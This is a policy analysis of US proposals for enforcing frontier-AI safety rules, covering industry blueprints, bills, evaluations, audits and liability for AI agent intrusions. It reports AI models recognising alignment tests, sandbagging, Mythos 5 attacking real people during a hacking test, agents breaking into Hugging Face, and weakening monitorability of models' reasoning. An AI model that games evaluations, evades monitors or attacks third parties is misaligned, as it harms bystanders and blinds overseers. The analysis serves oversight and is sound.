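Requiring a judge's approval would push the government to present better evidence. Commerce's June letter gave no details of the danger, and a judge would have asked for them. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have had to show that the Fable jailbreak posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. That would have been difficult if weaker public models could find the same software flaws. But judges cannot test a model themselves, so they would have to choose between the government's experts and the company's, and the company's experts would usually know the model better.

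A judge also offers more protection against political misuse. A president can dismiss a Commerce Secretary who refuses to punish a company he dislikes, but he cannot dismiss a federal judge. Anthropic has good reason to value this protection, because the Trump administration had already banned it from the Pentagon in February, before the June order.

Favoritism is harder to prevent. A judge can rule only on the cases that Commerce brings, so a Secretary who wanted to protect a friendly company could ignore an evaluator's warning. Under Anthropic's draft no other agency could step in, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar restriction. Congress could reduce the danger by making the Secretary explain to its committees, within a few days, why he or she did not request a suspension after such a warning.

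Under ARI's blueprint, an official's order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If officials suspended a model on March 5, as in the FRONTIER Act example, they would have to ask a court by March 8. The order would continue while the court considered the request, but lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. US intelligence law already has a similar rule for emergencies, when the attorney general can approve secret surveillance of a suspected spy but must apply to a special court within seven days.

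This looks like the best of the three designs because the government can act the same day but must quickly justify itself to a judge, rather than making the company wait more than a month to sue. But another part of the blueprint could undermine that protection. When a regulator and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the blueprint would halt development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. Without a deadline, an official could keep a model off the market just by continuing to disagree.

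### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint, published on June 2, would base a federal statute on the shared parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". Developers would publish safety frameworks, hire an auditor every year and report serious incidents. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, but the blueprint would give no one the power to stop a model.

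CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. OpenAI writes that if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In a June 18 critique of the blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that this deadline makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI could evaluate only one model at a time and needed three weeks for each, it would finish about 17 a year. If five developers each released a covered model every two months, about 13 of the 30 models released that year would go out without an evaluation. Khan suggests giving CAISI more money or a limited extension when it runs late.

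Khan's main criticism is that Congress could displace state laws on the day it passed a statute, while the federal tests would take years to develop. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and CAISI would need staff, secure computers and certified assessors. In the meantime, developers might face neither California's law, which is already in force, nor a working federal replacement. As a warning, she cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

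OpenAI would reply that it wants preemption only with a comprehensive federal framework "in place". That wording helps only if "in place" means the tests are running, not just that the president has signed the law. Congress could remove the doubt by keeping state laws in force until CAISI has completed a set number of evaluations.

Another gap in the blueprint's incident-reporting duty is that it covers only "deployed models", which would leave out the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The company would have outside assessors periodically review powerful models that developers use internally, but those reviews would not replace prompt notice of a break-in. ARI's blueprint avoids the problem by counting internal use as deployment.

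### Google's industry body

Google would give the main role to a new independent body with industry backing and federal oversight. Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), proposed in June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* that the body set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify voluntary audits. Google calls it the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization and models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI*.

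FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It can fine brokers or ban them from the business, so an industry organization can have real power. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, so they cannot avoid its inspections. If audits of AI companies were voluntary, the company that most needed one could refuse it.

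FINRA also oversees thousands of firms, and no single broker can easily control it. A body for frontier AI might have five or six important members, each with a strong interest in what the standards require.

### Companies drafting their own rules

These three companies are drafting rules for themselves, and they would benefit from weak enforcement. Strict rules could also help them if smaller competitors could not afford to comply. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for a government power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic's proposal weakens that charge by exempting most start-ups, since its rules would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year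 on AI research and development.

Lawmakers in both parties are wary of working with the companies at all. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted his company's blueprint at the Capitol in June, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that Republican critics such as Josh Hawley did not want to give the industry anything like a win.

But a legislature that ignored the companies would probably write worse rules. Their staff have seen how models fail, know which safeguards work and can predict which tests a developer could cheat on. Khan thinks some industry input is unavoidable, because much of the expertise exists only inside the companies. She wants the government to publish its testing methods, have independent experts check them and make the final decision on what they contain. Otherwise, she warns, a neutral statute could depend on benchmarks that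 the industry had effectively written.

ARI also accepts that developers' knowledge should inform the rules but says they cannot write rules that bind them. It argues that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each weakened or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. On September 16 it joined 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, in a letter to Senate leaders. The letter, which ARI (2026) published, set three minimum conditions for a federal law:

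- The government, not AI companies, sets binding safety standards.
- Independent audits are mandatory.
- States can go further than the federal rules.

None of the company proposals clearly meets all three conditions. OpenAI would require audits and give CAISI a role in standards, but it would displace state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would require independent evaluation, but its draft would also override some state laws, and its June framework leaves each developer to write its own safety rules. Google's proposal doesn't meet the second condition because its audits are voluntary.

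The third condition is the hardest for the companies to accept because they want one set of rules for the whole country. In return, ARI's blueprint would let compliance with federal law automatically satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement, so a developer would need to do extra work only where a state's rules were stricter.

### After the midterm elections

In October the Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie said he wanted a deal on a bill after the election and before the new Congress began in January, while Ted Lieu doubted that a comprehensive package could pass (MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*). By mid-November Crowell & Moring thought Congress might use the remaining weeks to restrict exports of AI chips.

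Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk next year, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He will no longer chair the Commerce Committee by then. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on December 1, and his office has promised an AI agenda for January. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants a new committee on AI. In the House, more than two dozen members have joined a bipartisan AI safety caucus, Lau and colleagues report.

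As of December 4, lawmakers had not agreed on the main ideas for a bill or on whether it should displace state laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump can veto any bill they pass. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with the White House's March framework. That could make it easier to agree on protecting children, but it would not help much with the other high-priority harms, which the framework leaves out.

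## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Few of the laws, bills and orders on the high-priority harms answer all five questions about enforceability. Most are fairly specific about whom they cover and the penalties for violations, but much vaguer about how safe a model has to be.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a model | Cost of a violation |
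|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US obscenity statute on CSAM (in force) | An image | Congress and the courts | Police and prosecutors | Nobody | 5 to 20 years in prison for making, sending or receiving one |
| Take It Down Act's removal duty (in force) | A valid request | Congress | FTC | Nobody | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| British ban on CSAM generators (enacted) | Making, owning or supplying the tool | Parliament | Police | Nobody, if it is a general-purpose model | Up to 5 years in prison |
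| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws (California's in force) | Computing and revenue | The developer | Attorney general, plus auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation in California, $3 million in the others |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Computing or official designation | EU law, with risk levels that developers propose | AI Office | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
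| Executive Order 14409 review (voluntary) | A developer's request | NSA | NSA | Nobody | None |
| June 2026 export letter (withdrawn) | A reported jailbreak | No published standard | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Prosecution |
| September Accord (voluntary) | Signing it | The companies | Internal teams and hired auditors | The companies | None |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (bill) | A sale of synthetic DNA | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Nobody, but sellers can refuse an order | Civil penalties |
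| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Company size; for an order, an incident outside testing | Homeland Security | Homeland Security | Secretary of Homeland Security | Up to $20 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Computing, with more duties for larger developers | The developer, within federal minimums | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Up to $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
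| S. 5061 (bill) | Dangerous capability | Nobody, for release | NSA | Nobody | At least $100,000 a day |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Computing | Nobody, for release | Energy Department | Nobody, clearly | At least $1 million a day |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Developing advanced AI | A new department | The new department | The new department | Up to 20 years in prison, or dissolution of the company |
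| Anthropic's draft bill (unpublished) | Computing, plus revenue or spending | The developer | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Possible fines, under the company's June framework |

Of the rules now in force for frontier models, only the EU's both require developers to reduce risk and let an official withdraw a model. California can fine a developer but can't stop its model. The Commerce Department stopped two models in June without first publishing a standard for doing so.

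S. 5061 and S. 2938 set large minimum fines for refusing to cooperate with the government, not for releasing a dangerous model, so a large penalty doesn't necessarily mean a strict safety rule.

### Why one rule will not fit all four harms

Congress can ban an abusive image of a real child outright because the image has no legitimate use for the law to protect. A prosecutor doesn't have to estimate what the image generator adds to an offender's abilities. The difficult cases come earlier, when a developer tests a model or a company sells a photo-editing tool, because some of this conduct is harmless or even useful.

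Help with biology or computer security has good uses. A protocol for growing viruses can help someone make a vaccine, and a program that exploits a software flaw can show a hospital which computers to repair. A legislature therefore has to decide where to set the limit on dangerous help and who may be exempt from it. Officials need technical expertise to make these decisions, and they have to revisit them when a more capable model arrives.

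They can avoid some of that work when an attacker needs a physical material, because a DNA supplier can refuse an order whatever model the customer used. Cyberattacks have no equivalent supplier, so preventing them depends more on the models themselves and on how quickly people install fixes.

Loss of control can happen before a developer has any customers, so a rule for it has to cover internal use. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act do, but they mostly leave developers to describe their own precautions. In an exchange reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which is separate from its main safety framework, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, a state enforcing that document could hold Anthropic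 to few promises about internal use.

Outsiders can examine how a company uses AI internally if the company agrees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily, so the pilot shows that such checks are practical but not that a reluctant company would accept one.

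Even a rule that covers internal use can fail if the tests are poor, if models change faster than the rules, or if nobody has the staff to check compliance. A statute can require tests, updates and inspections, but that doesn't ensure anyone is able to carry them out.

### Models that recognize tests

On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results that weaken the case for relying on tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation gives a model a chance to do something its developer would not want, such as disabling a monitor, and records whether it does.

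A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and may not behave any better because it considered this. But evaluators are left with very few cases in which the model showed no sign of suspicion. If a regulator runs 500 scenarios and the model shows suspicion in 96% of them, only 20 remain. If the model misbehaves once in every 100 runs when it suspects nothing, there is only about an 18% chance that those 20 runs will include even one instance. The regulator would probably see no misbehavior in them and learn little from that.

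Models' ability to recognize tests is probably the biggest problem for rules on loss of control, which depend on how a model tends to behave. For weapons and hacking, testers mostly need to know what it can do. A model could hide an ability by performing badly on purpose, but a working exploit shows the ability even if the model recognized the test.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

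This seems to be because many models guessed wrong about what the test measured. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they should resist malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers matched test and real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, a regulator who assumed that models always behave better in tests would have been wrong about these six.

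A bad test result still deserves attention. During a UK AISI hacking test in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation.

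A testing rule should therefore require developers to investigate a bad result, including by checking records of real use, but should not treat a good result as enough to clear a model for release. None of the bills in the table distinguishes between good and bad results in this way.

Checking real use is also difficult. Developers now often have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. UK AISI had been more reassuring about current systems in May, when its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concluded from 25 expert interviews that existing methods largely worked well but depended on conditions that were likely to weaken. The experts disagreed about whether scenarios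 designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence at all.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. It listed as a limitation that the models might recognize evaluations more often than the company believed.

METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

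With evidence like this, a verifier's decision would depend heavily on the wording of the law. METR's review would support approval if the verifier had to decide whether the model's current risk was acceptable, but refusal if the developer had to show that its safeguards would work on a more capable model. The FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs a model's benefits against its risk, is closer to the first standard. A model could pass because it was still too weak to do much damage, and its approval would be little evidence that its successor was safe.

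Other METR reviews reached similar conclusions. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought the company's February report did not adequately support that conclusion, in part because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR relied partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

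These reviews are a good argument for outside assessment, because METR found weaknesses that Anthropic had not fixed. They also show how much an assessor may have to rely on judgment, because an auditor who only checked whether Anthropic had published its report on time would have found nothing wrong.

### How quickly the models change

An approval that depends on a model's weakness becomes outdated as models improve. METR measures part of that improvement with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

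The table below shows what that rate would mean if it continued while the government prepared its rules.

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days, the deadline for the FRONTIER Act's first rules | 1.6 | About threefold | About 84 hours |
| One year | 3.3 | About tenfold | About 270 hours |
| 18 months, roughly the earliest start for its verifiers | 5 | 32-fold | About 860 hours |

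The growth rate seems more reliable than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in either direction would put growth over a year between about eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, so 27 hours might really be 12 or 62. The reanalysis could not rule out a bias in the doubling time that would arise if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks.

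METR's measure does not show that models become ten times as dangerous in a year, or that they can do ten times as much of an ordinary job. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real work: a computer could score all the tasks, none involved other agents, and few had penalties for mistakes. An attacker who sets off an alarm may lose access for good, so a real intrusion can be harder than a test of the same length. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real work, and that the gap is growing.

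Models also do less well where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This makes it harder for regulators to use AI to make up for a shortage of human testers.

The trend is probably most informative about hacking, since a computer can check whether an exploit works. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported UK AISI's separate estimate for cyber tasks, a doubling every 4.7 months, or about sixfold in a year. The institute limited how much text the models could process in those tests, so the models may have been capable of more. The trend is less informative about making a virus, which also takes manual skill, and tells us almost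 nothing about CSAM, which image generators can already produce.

For hacking in particular, Congress could define the harm in statute and let an agency update the tests and thresholds, which would be wiser than writing a fixed list of dangerous abilities into law. The agency would need to be able to both raise and lower thresholds, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow for computing power. Approvals should also expire. Under that bill, a verifier would report at least every six months, and on METR's trend the length of tasks AI models can complete could triple between reports. The verifier would also have to report new information within seven days, but this helps only if someone keeps looking for it.

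### What the government can afford to check

Frequent testing takes money and staff, and CAISI has little of either. It is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. The head of its parent institute is also its acting director.

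The House discussion draft of June 2026 would have given CAISI $100 million a year. If CAISI had to test 30 models a year and spent its whole budget on testing, it would have about $333,000 per model at present and about $3.3 million under the draft. The larger sum could pay for repeated trials with human participants and secure computers, while the smaller one would probably limit CAISI to automated tests and a few specialists. The FRONTIER Act specifies no sum, so Congress could create a much more ambitious system without funding it adequately.

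More money would not settle who controls the center's findings. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to The Information, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics could influence the findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

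Both could be true. The center's closeness to the White House is acceptable while its findings are only advice, but it would be a serious problem if a finding could take one company's product off the market and leave a competitor's on sale. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the center to publish at least a summary of each assessment. It could take both steps before agreeing on anything else about frontier AI.

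### Too few outside assessors

Private auditors and verifiers could do some of the checking, but a few organizations already do much of it. METR alone has assessed internal agents at four developers, reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports, examined the Hugging Face break-in and tested the model behind Mythos 5.2. If the largest companies needed both an Illinois auditor and a FRONTIER Act verifier, they would compete for the same few experts.

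Training many more assessors quickly will be hard, because they need to understand how frontier models fail, and most people who do learned it at the companies they would be assessing. Anthropic is now publicly traded, so a former employee who wanted to audit it might first have to sell their shares. Federal laboratories could supply experts in weapons and hacking, but they have less experience with models that escape their developers' control.

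The companies also decide what outsiders can do. According to the Associated Press, they can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. METR's terms with Anthropic have varied. For the October review, METR relied only on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, though it removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got much more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

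That is a legitimate reason to keep evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator who can keep secrets. The October review shows why a regulator should see the whole record. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The FRONTIER Act is stronger on this point than the voluntary arrangements because it would give verifiers full access.

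### What lawsuits can still add

Two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue. Such a lawsuit would come only after the harm, but it could work even if CAISI had no money and nobody had a good test, because the victim would already know that the harm had happened.

Existing law fits these cases poorly. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some hacking victims sue, but its main provisions require intentional access or damage, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Act also excludes claims for negligent software design. A victim could try an ordinary negligence claim, but courts in many states limit those claims when the loss is purely financial.

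A right to sue could also reveal facts that a voluntary review does not examine. In a lawsuit, a company in Hugging Face's position could ask a judge to order the release of records from before the one week that OpenAI's outside reviewers examined. Regulators could then use the evidence from court to improve their rules.

Shavell's concern about firms that cannot pay also applies less to an intrusion than to a pandemic. A developer with $2 billion in assets can easily reimburse a victim that spent $5 million investigating an intrusion and repairing its systems. The risk of having to pay might persuade the developer to monitor its agents more closely, even if its models were too small for the frontier laws to cover.

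If a victim had to prove that the developer was careless, the court would have to decide what counts as reasonable care, the same question that troubled the Senate negotiators. A rule that made developers pay for any intrusion by their agents would avoid that question, but careful developers would have to pay too. That seems fair when the victim never agreed to take part in a test, and the developer can much more easily prevent the intrusion or insure against it.

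The victim also has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face knew only because OpenAI told it. Suppose an intrusion costs its victim $4 million, a developer could prevent it for $2 million, and only one victim in four identifies the developer. The developer's expected damages are then $1 million, so it saves money by not preventing the intrusion. If a law made developers keep records of what their agents do and notify anyone whose systems the agents enter, and three victims in four identified the developer as a result, the expected damages would rise to $3 million and prevention would be cheaper.
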